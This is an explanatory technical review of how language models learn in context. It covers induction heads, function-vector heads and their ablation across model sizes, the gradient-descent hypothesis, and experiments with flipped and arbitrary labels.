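When demonstrations label favourable reviews "foo", a model has to connect reviews with labels before it can answer. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head that might do this. Induction heads, which were first understood in two-layer models, copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task. Which kind matters more depends on the model's size and on how in-context learning is measured.

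### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A, and the model has to predict the next one. An induction circuit predicts B, because B followed A earlier. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. At every position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The positions then hold this information:

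| Position | Token | Token before it | Match with the current token, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

The induction head works at position 4, in a later layer. Its query represents the current token, A, and each key represents the token before its position. The only match is at position 2, so the head puts most of its attention there. The value at position 2 represents B, and the head's output raises the logit of B.

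Without the previous-token head, the key at position 2 would contain information only about B, so a query for A would not match it. An ordinary one-layer model therefore can't build this circuit.

The induction circuit can repeat pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, but it also causes predictable mistakes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they predicted the start of "Dursley" again.

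Heads in large models are hard to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. More than one circuit can pass this test. The researchers saw signs in GPT-2 of a different circuit, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Finding an induction head in a large model therefore doesn't show that the model uses the circuit described above.

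### The jump in in-context learning during training

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used the term more broadly than this report has so far. A model usually predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones because it has more context, and they counted that whole improvement as in-context learning. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss is better. Their score compares the average loss at two positions:

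$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

(They subtracted in the opposite order, which changes only the sign.)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 decoder-only models, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It scores in-context learning by how much lower the average loss is at position 500 than at position 50. In the models with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed roughly constant. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models did not develop induction heads, and their scores stayed low.

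The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the jump. The models may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would have let several useful mechanisms form together. The researchers therefore changed the design of some models, so that each key became a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

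Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, a single layer can form an induction head, because the key at B already contains information about A. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This supports a causal link between induction heads and the jump, although the change made less difference to models that already had many layers.

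The most direct evidence came from ablating heads in the small models. In attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, ablating induction heads clearly reduced the score, but it was harder to tell whether they accounted for most of it, because attention and feed-forward layers could also produce in-context learning together. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models.

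### The argument from small to large models

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

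The argument for large models relied on their similarity to small ones. Models of all sizes went through a similar jump, reached a similar score and formed induction heads at about the same time. The researchers reasoned that if the mechanism changed with size, they would probably have seen a sign of it in at least one of their measurements.

One reason for caution is that the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, compared with 200 of each small one, so they could not time the events as precisely. They also recognised that a larger model has more heads, which leaves room for mechanisms that a small model can't fit. If these mechanisms formed during the same jump, they could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, and the score would look the same.

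The score is also a poor way to detect differences between model sizes. It was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model predicted tokens better throughout, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, long before position 50. The score may not capture what makes large models better at learning tasks from a prompt.

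The researchers found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head and also did something more abstract. In one test, the text consisted of short phrases with numerical labels: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. When the model was about to label a new phrase, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases of the same type, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly. The task closely resembles learning from demonstrations, so induction heads could plausibly help with such learning. Without an ablation, however, the example doesn't show how much the head contributed to the answer.

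Evidence from a larger model has the same limitation. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) examined OPT-66B, Meta's 66-billion-parameter model. A small set of its heads attended as induction heads do, and heads that were important for answering with demonstrations generally showed this behaviour more strongly than heads that were important for answering without demonstrations. But a head with a high induction score can be important because of something else it does.

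### Copying random tokens in Pythia

If induction heads carry out a general copying rule, models should be able to repeat sequences they have never seen. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested this on ten sizes of Pythia. In one version, the prompt contained ten random tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the original ten again. The model had to produce the target:

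| Pythia model | Correct |
|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 4.8% |
| 160 million | 51.8% |
| 410 million | 99.3% |
| 12 billion | 99.9% |

The models can't have memorised these sequences, because the researchers generated them at random. The result for the 160-million-parameter model is further evidence against Venkatesh's conclusion that the model has no working induction circuit.

However, the models copied rare tokens less reliably. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token was from its number in the vocabulary, since tokenizers usually assign lower numbers to more common tokens. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this number correlated with copying accuracy at −0.76. They argue that this contradicts the description of induction as a rule that applies whatever tokens A and B are.

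The effect of rarity doesn't rule out a copying algorithm. A circuit that compares tokens could apply the same rule every time and still fail on rare tokens if the model had learned poor embeddings for them. But because of the effect, a test on common words can overstate how well a head copies in general.

A different task gives stronger evidence against a simple, general algorithm. Each demonstration listed four random words and then repeated the one in a fixed position, and the model had to apply the same rule to four new words. The 12-billion-parameter model was right 77.8% of the time for the first position and 90.1% for the last, but only 22.4% for the second and 29.7% for the third, close to the 25% expected from picking one of the four words at random. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but falls short of a symbolic algorithm that works regardless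 of the tokens and the task.

### How researchers find function-vector heads

Copying can't explain every answer. In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the right answer is "slow", a word that appears nowhere in the text. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups independently found that models form a compact representation of such a task, which they called a task vector or a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for the heads that carry it with a form of activation patching:

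1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that "hot" might be paired with "small".
3. They ran each shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from the intact prompts.

The head's function-vector score is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled, one head replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled}).$$

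For example, if the model gives "slow" a probability of 10% on a shuffled prompt and 25% after the replacement, the score is 0.15. The average comes from prompts with many different answers, so it contains little information about "slow". The head must therefore be supplying information about the task, such as that the answer should be an antonym.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added it to the residual stream on shuffled prompts, most of the models recovered most of their normal accuracy. The main exception was the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.

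### Ablating both kinds of head in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt then compared function-vector heads and induction heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The smallest model had 70 million parameters. They gave every head a function-vector score and an induction score. The induction score was the head's average attention to the correct earlier token in repeated random sequences. They treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the function-vector heads and the induction heads, respectively.

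Induction heads and function-vector heads had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. But in most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. Ablating induction heads could therefore reduce accuracy because some of them also carry information about the task.

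To separate the effects, the researchers ablated induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, and then did the reverse. They ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the results with ablating random heads. They measured accuracy with ten demonstrations per prompt on 19 tasks that had not been used to choose the function-vector heads.

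Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially even when the induction heads stayed intact. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while leaving function-vector heads intact reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest Pythia model, and the difference grew with model size. A researcher who studied only the smallest model could reasonably conclude that both mechanisms matter equally, but that conclusion would not hold for the larger models.

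The control helps explain why earlier studies reached a different conclusion. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) also used accuracy on specific tasks and argued that induction heads were essential. Yin and Steinhardt reproduced the drop in accuracy when they ablated induction heads, but most of the drop disappeared when they left the function-vector heads intact.

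The comparison still somewhat favours function-vector heads. Researchers select these heads because they affect answers to prompts with demonstrations, so they are likely to matter for similar tasks, whereas induction heads are selected by where they attend in random text. The trend with size is also less certain for the smallest models. The 70-million-parameter Pythia has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 heads in the largest models.

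### Accuracy on tasks and loss later in a text

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the score that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much a model's predictions improve from position 50 to position 500, and found the opposite. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this improvement more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either kind of head had little more effect than ablating random heads. Researchers therefore disagree about which heads drive in-context learning partly because they define the term differently.

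Measuring in-context learning as the loss at position 50 minus the loss at position 500 can also hide damage. Suppose ablating function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.5 nats at both positions. The model has become worse throughout the text, but its score hasn't changed. If ablating induction heads raises the loss by 0.1 nats at position 50 and 0.3 at position 500, the score falls by 0.2, even though this ablation does less harm at both positions.

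*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Ablating induction heads damaged the score more than ablating function-vector heads did, and the harm increased later in the text. But when the researchers ablated 9% of the heads and measured the loss itself, removing function-vector heads raised it more, even at late positions.

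Their study also shows that the balance depends on more than size. They compared the ordinary model with two others trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of layers, which then trained separately. The other ran one block of layers twice, so it applied 36 layers using only 28 distinct ones. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for task accuracy in all three models, but removing larger fractions of the induction heads reduced accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

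Copying layers to grow the model also copied induction heads. The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original four-layer model. Two models with the same depth and training text can therefore depend on induction heads to different degrees because their developers built up the layers differently.

### Heads that change type during training

The two kinds of head are also connected in how they develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until training ended.

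Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction.

One explanation is that induction is easier to learn and provides a starting point for the more useful function-vector mechanism. Consistent with this, task accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads appeared. But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head.

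Another explanation is that these heads keep performing induction but add other functions, which makes their attention on random sequences look less like that of a pure induction head. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because ablating function-vector heads without high induction scores also did substantial damage. Suppressing induction heads during training would test more directly whether function-vector heads need them to form. So far, the evidence consists of changes in scores, which show that heads change type but not that induction heads make the later mechanism possible.

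### From detecting a task to carrying it out

Function-vector heads carry information about a task to the end of the prompt, but this doesn't explain how the model identifies the task. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's first Gemma model, in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features, and a form of attribution patching to find which features affected its answers.

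In the antonym prompt, task-detection features become active at "cold" and "small" because each word completes a pair of opposites. These features act through attention heads and feed-forward layers to activate task-execution features at the final arrow. The execution features then make an antonym of "fast" more likely.

The two types of feature were active at almost entirely different positions. Answer words in the prompt accounted for 96.8% of the detection features' total activation, and arrows accounted for 89.8% of the execution features' total. In ordinary text, an execution feature for antonyms was also active at "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair. The model therefore seems to predict opposites in prompts with demonstrations using a feature that it also uses in other text.

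To test whether detection features cause execution features to activate, the researchers removed the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed. In most tasks, the corresponding execution features became substantially less active. The link was weak in two tasks, including naming a person's profession, so the same account may not cover every kind of task. Related tasks also shared features. For example, removing detection features for one translation task affected execution features for others.

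The circuit is much larger than this description suggests. Keeping about 500 features, counted separately for each type of token, preserved 60% of the model's performance on average. The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of 18, so it left out the early processing that recognises the words. Kharlapenko and colleagues also found execution features in other models, but traced the full connection from detection to execution only in this one.

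Each demonstration seems to make a separate contribution to the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, restricted attention so that the end of the prompt could read only one demonstration and the question, and recorded the resulting function vector $v_i$. They then tried to reconstruct the vector from the full prompt as a weighted sum:

$$v_{\text{full}} \approx \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

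The weights depended on each demonstration's position and were the same for every prompt in a batch. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones. They also kept most of their effect when the researchers added them to prompts without demonstrations.

The model adds up the demonstrations' contributions but doesn't weight them equally. When some demonstrations fitted two rules and others fitted only one, the function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This difference grew when information could pass between demonstrations through attention. The model had evidently begun to distinguish the informative examples before the function-vector heads processed them.

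### Heads that oppose the correct answer

Some heads that respond to the demonstrations make the right answer less likely. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied this in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers with a label, A or B, and asked for the label of a fifth. In one example, the label was A if the numbers added up to more than 7:

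```
3,5,A  1,2,B  4,5,A  2,3,B  6,3,
```

The correct answer is A, since 6 + 3 = 9. Wang identified heads that supported the correct label, called writers, and heads that opposed it, called cancellers. The next table shows how the log-odds of the correct label changed, in nats, when their outputs were set to zero on 500 new prompts. These figures come from a group of rules that includes the one in the example:

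| Pythia model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1 billion | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| 1.4 billion | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |

In the smallest of these models, the two groups almost exactly cancelled each other out, so ablating them together would suggest that they had no effect on the log-odds.

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all three models, on both this group of rules and another based on remainders. The models were still poor at the tasks, since the largest gain took the 410-million-parameter model from 54.6% to only 61.4%, with two possible labels. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points, so this didn't always help.

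A model might keep such heads because they are useful elsewhere. In Wang's tests, one group of cancellers supported the correct answers on antonyms but opposed them on questions about capital cities. "Canceller" therefore describes what a head does in one task, and a list of cancellers from that task may not apply to another.

These results may not be about exactly the same heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied. Wang chose candidate heads by how much their direct contribution to the answer depended on the demonstrations' labels. The usual function-vector score ranks heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer, so heads that lower it rank last, and an ablation of the top 2% would leave them out.

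### The same task in a different format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that a function vector for antonyms depends heavily on how the prompt presents the task, which suggests that it isn't a general representation of "opposite". They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion on seven tasks, including antonyms, translation and past tenses. Each task came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

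Function vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. To look for a more stable representation, the researchers compared each attention head's outputs across all the prompts. They selected heads whose outputs were similar whenever the task was the same, regardless of format, and called the sum of those outputs a concept vector.

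These were mostly different heads from the ones with the largest causal effects. The top 20 heads on each measure had between zero and four in common, depending on the model. Patching activations between prompts of different formats identified the same causal heads, so the mismatch wasn't caused by patching only between prompts of the same format.

The difference was clear when they used the vectors to steer the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In one example, the prompt contained three antonym pairs and then two translations from English to French, and ended with "salty →". The model favoured the French translation. Adding an antonym vector changed the probabilities of these words or parts of words, in percentage points:

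| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted the bracket that comes before an answer's letter. The concept vector promoted "sweet" in each case. Across the tasks, function vectors usually had the stronger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't.

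The heads that drive an answer may therefore encode the task together with the expected answer format. This complicates comparisons between small and large models. If researchers used open questions for one model and multiple choice for the other, they could find very different function vectors even if both models handled the formats in the same way.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

The proposal that in-context learning is a hidden form of gradient descent starts from what a transformer could compute in principle. The best-known construction, by von Oswald and colleagues, uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.

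Suppose the demonstrations are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is what number goes with 3. One way to answer is to fit a line $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$. Take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss:

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\big[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\big].$$

The gradient at $w = 0$ is $-(1\times2) - (2\times4) = -10$. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives

$$w = 0 - 0.2\times(-10) = 2,$$

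so the prediction for 3 is 6.

Linear attention can produce the same answer without calculating a gradient. Let each demonstration's input be its key and its output be its value, and let the query be 3. The attention weights are the products of the query with the keys, 3 and 6. Multiplying them by the values, adding the results and scaling by 0.2 gives

$$0.2\times\big[(3\times1)\times2 + (3\times2)\times4\big] = 0.2\times(6+24) = 6.$$

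The agreement doesn't depend on these particular numbers. When the initial weight is zero, both methods calculate

$$\eta\sum_i y_i x_i x_{\text{query}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, both would give 3. A step size of 0.2 happens to reach the best-fitting line in one step, because it equals $1/(1^2+2^2)$.

An ordinary attention head would instead use a softmax, which turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. Its output, the weighted average of the values 2 and 4, would be about 3.9. This average always lies between 2 and 4, so the model can't get 6 from the head unless another part rescales the output.

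The construction proves that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a step of gradient descent, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. In *Revisiting the Hypothesis*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) stress that the supporting experiments used transformers trained specifically to learn in context, an objection Zhou and colleagues also describe.

Even the toy models may use different methods at different sizes. Shen and colleagues recount that one group found behaviour like gradient descent only in small transformers, while larger ones behaved more like an exact least-squares solution. Von Oswald and colleagues argued that larger transformers also use gradient descent, after first transforming the data.

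### Testing the gradient-descent theory on LLaMA

Shen and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a model trained on ordinary text. They first compared its weights with those in the construction. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would have to be zero, but far fewer of LLaMA's entries were close to zero. This rules out a literal copy of the construction. However, a model could perform an equivalent calculation with its activations expressed along different axes, in which case few of the entries would need to be zero.

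The step size is a more serious problem. With a third demonstration, (3, 6), the same step of 0.2 would give $w = 0.2\times(2+8+18) = 5.6$ and a prediction of 16.8 instead of 6. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction divides the step by the number of demonstrations, but it doesn't explain how a model would learn to do this.

Gradient descent on the whole set of demonstrations adds up the same terms in any order, so the resulting weight is always the same, but LLaMA's answers depended on the order. When the researchers gave it eight demonstrations from a news-classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied far more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples with gradient descent, and more than those of copies fine-tuned with two common variants of gradient descent.

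This is good evidence that LLaMA doesn't perform ordinary gradient descent on the full set of demonstrations, but it doesn't rule out every similar learning algorithm. For example, a method that gave more weight to recent demonstrations would depend on their order, and attribution studies have found such a preference in language models.

Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA's answers after reading up to eight demonstrations with its answers after fine-tuning on them. The two procedures sometimes reached similar accuracy, but they produced different probabilities over the vocabulary and different sets of ten most likely tokens. These differences remained when the researchers fine-tuned only the parts of the model where earlier work had suggested a hidden learner might be.

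However, the fine-tuned models went through the examples 200 times, and a hidden learner that took one step in each of a few dozen layers might produce different results from one that continued until it converged. The researchers also couldn't test every subset of weights. Their experiments are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning, but some part of a pretrained model could still do something like gradient descent.

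### Implicit weight updates

In 2025, Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google revived part of the idea in *Learning without training*, which showed that a prompt's effect on a feed-forward layer is mathematically the same as a change to that layer's weights.

Let $a$ be the vector that enters the layer for a question on its own, and $a + d$ the vector when demonstrations come first. The layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$, and

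$$W(a+d) = \left(W + \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\right)a.$$

The right-hand side has the original input, without the demonstrations, and a changed matrix. The stored weights stay the same, but the layer responds as if someone had updated them. (In a complete transformer layer, the change also travels past the feed-forward step in the residual stream, which requires an adjustment to a bias as well.)

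The equation holds exactly in pretrained models, without requiring linear attention or specially constructed weights, so it restores the idea that a prompt can act like a weight update. It doesn't show that the model learns by reducing its error on the demonstrations, because the equation also holds for a prompt full of irrelevant text, or for a model with random weights that can't learn anything from context.

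The update also depends on the question. Suppose $W = 2$, and for one question the demonstrations change the layer's input from 3 to 5. The output is 10, which is what a weight of $3\tfrac13$ would give for the original input. If the demonstrations change the input for another question from 1 to 3, the output is 6, and the equivalent weight is 6. Fine-tuning would produce one new weight for both questions.

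Dherin and colleagues also rewrote the sequence of changes that occur while the model reads more of the prompt as gradient-descent steps. But each step has its own loss, which they define from the change itself, so a step need not improve the model's answers to the demonstrations. The same equations apply to a two-layer model and to one with 70 billion parameters, so they can't be used to tell whether the two learn from a prompt in the same way.

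## How in-context learning from flipped or arbitrary labels changes with size

To find out how far a model relies on its semantic prior and how far on the demonstrations, researchers change the labels. These are the usual changes, applied to a short sentiment prompt:

| Review | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold. | negative | positive | foo |
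| We loved every song. | positive | negative | bar |
| The film was a delight. | *positive* | *negative* | *bar* |

The answers in italics are the ones a model should give if it follows the demonstrations.

Flipped labels set the demonstrations against the semantic prior. Arbitrary labels remove the prior instead, so the model has no earlier belief to overcome.

### Accuracy above, at and below 50%

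In flipped-label tests, researchers usually go on scoring answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations gets a low score. Suppose there are two labels, the model judges the sentiment of a review correctly with probability $a$, and it follows the flip on a share $f$ of the prompts. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)f.$$

With $a = 0.9$, a model that ignores the flip scores 90%, and one that follows it a quarter of the time scores 70%. A model that always follows it scores 10%, because reversing the label of a misjudged review makes it correct. Accuracy well above 50% therefore means that the model mostly follows its prior, and accuracy well below 50% means that it mostly follows the demonstrations.

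An accuracy near 50% can mean that the model follows the flip on half of the prompts, picks labels at random, or gives the same label every time, as the smallest GPT-2 nearly did in the comparison with InstructGPT. If a model can't do the task even without the flip, $a$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 50% for any $f$.

Accuracy can also make a gradual difference look like a sudden one. Suppose two models each favour the true label by 3 nats after ordinary demonstrations. If flipped demonstrations shift the log-odds towards the flipped label by 2 nats in one model and 4 in the other, the first still gives the true label and the second gives the flipped one.

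Results with arbitrary labels are simpler to interpret. An accuracy of 50% suggests that the model learned nothing about which label goes with which class, and 100% is a perfect score.

### Five model families in 2023

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran both tests on OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models and on Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a two-label task, and they used 100 test items per dataset.

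As the researchers flipped more of the labels, the smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often didn't fall below 50% even when every label was wrong. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If its ability to judge the items didn't change, that drop implies it followed the flip about 84% of the time. PaLM fell as low as 31%, while GPT-3 models dropped to around chance but not below it.

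With 100 items in each of five or six datasets, the sampling error on an average is only about four percentage points, too small to explain the large falls. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges with model size. They found this surprising because larger models presumably have stronger priors.

Size also helped with arbitrary labels. Replacing ordinary labels with "foo" and "bar" hurt small models more than large ones, and larger models gained more from extra demonstrations. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. But on film reviews and several other datasets, even small models did better than chance. This ability doesn't require a very large model, since Gao and Gao's 4-billion-parameter model also learned invented labels.

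Tests with flipped labels and tests with arbitrary labels measure different abilities. The InstructGPT model text-curie-001 scored 94% on film reviews with arbitrary labels in one experiment. On the same dataset, it was 74 points worse at following flipped labels than arbitrary ones. It could evidently learn to match reviews to new labels, but not to labels that already meant the opposite.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses a task without word meanings. Qwen3 models received up to 49 pairs of numbers generated by an unknown function and had to predict the output at a new point. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made noticeably smaller errors than the one with 8 billion, but did not differ significantly from each other. The benefit of size may therefore level off on tasks like this, although three sizes are too few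 to establish where.

### Other explanations for the size effect

The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion parameters, yet Wei and colleagues classed it as small because it behaved like the small models. Their conclusion that large models follow flipped labels is therefore partly circular, because a model that didn't follow them could be classed as small whatever its parameter count.

GPT-3's result is partly due to its poor performance on the tasks. Even with correct labels, its largest version was at chance on two of the datasets, so its accuracy on those could not show whether it followed the flipped labels. But if it had followed them on the other datasets, its average accuracy would still have fallen below 50%, so poor performance doesn't fully explain the result.

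OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed that the models in each series grew in the order of their names. These models may also have differed in training. PaLM provides the cleanest comparison because its three models have known sizes and were trained on the same data in the same way.

Google made Flan-PaLM by training all three sizes of PaLM further on instructions. With flipped labels, none of the Flan-PaLM models scored below chance, not even the one with 540 billion parameters. The extra training improved results with arbitrary labels, where the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Instruction tuning thus seems to have made the models better at learning from demonstrations but also more reliant on the meanings of familiar labels.

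Training can also restore the ability to follow flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a method in which developers fine-tune a model on tasks with arbitrary labels. At every size tested, this made models much better at following flipped labels than instruction-tuned ones, although no flipped labels appeared in the fine-tuning data. (That study also flips the labels of the test items, so there an accuracy above 50% means that the model follows the demonstrations.)

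The effect of flipped labels also depends on the task. When Wei and colleagues asked models to separate subjective sentences from objective ones, flipped labels reduced accuracy in every model, even the smallest. The researchers could not explain why. The semantic prior may be weaker for this task, since "subjective" and "objective" are less common in ordinary text than "positive" and "negative", but nobody tested this.

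With arbitrary labels, the smallest Codex model did worse when the text around the examples used words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of "Input" and "Output", while the largest was mostly unaffected. The familiar words may have led the small model to rely on its prior. If so, a test using only one format would partly measure sensitivity to that format.

### A rate that can only be zero

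In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested whether more recent small models can follow flipped labels. The tests used eight Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks and with up to eight demonstrations. The "semantic override rate" was exactly zero across thousands of predictions. Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations can't override the meanings of labels in models of this size.

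The rate is zero by definition. Let $y$ be the true label, $\hat y$ the model's answer and $\phi(y)$ the label that the flipped demonstrations imply. The formula is

$$\text{override rate} = P\big(\hat y = y \ \text{ and } \ \hat y = \phi(y)\big).$$

When the researcher swaps "positive" and "negative", $\phi(y)$ never equals $y$. To count as an override, the answer for "The film was a delight" would have to be both "positive" and "negative". A model that followed every flipped demonstration would therefore get an override rate of zero, and so would a model that ignored them all. The same is true of the tasks with three labels, where the study moved each label to the next one in a cycle.

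The accuracies are more informative. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with instruction training:

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Eight correct | Eight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 60.2% | 74.8% | 53.9% |

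On SST-2, the model gave the correct label 47.4% of the time and the flipped label the other 52.6%. The flipped demonstrations halved its accuracy, but a score so close to 50% doesn't show whether the model followed them about half the time or answered roughly at random.

On QQP, even flipped demonstrations raised accuracy by 31 points compared with no demonstrations, perhaps because they showed the format and the available answers. SNLI has three labels, so guessing would score about 33%. With flipped demonstrations, the model gave the true label 53.9% of the time and the flipped one 23.8%, which suggests that its prior influenced its answers more than the demonstrations did.

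These results support the claim that eight demonstrations were not enough to make this Llama reliably reverse its labels, which is narrower than the study's claim. On the film reviews, one flipped demonstration reduced accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, while eight reduced it by more than 40. Accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped, and Wei and colleagues had used four times as many demonstrations for tasks with two labels.

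### The effect of more demonstrations

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used up to 128 demonstrations, mostly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treat in-context learning as a gradual accumulation of evidence for a new rule. After $N$ demonstrations, the log-odds of following it are roughly

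$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ reflects the prior, $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ how quickly additional demonstrations lose their effect.

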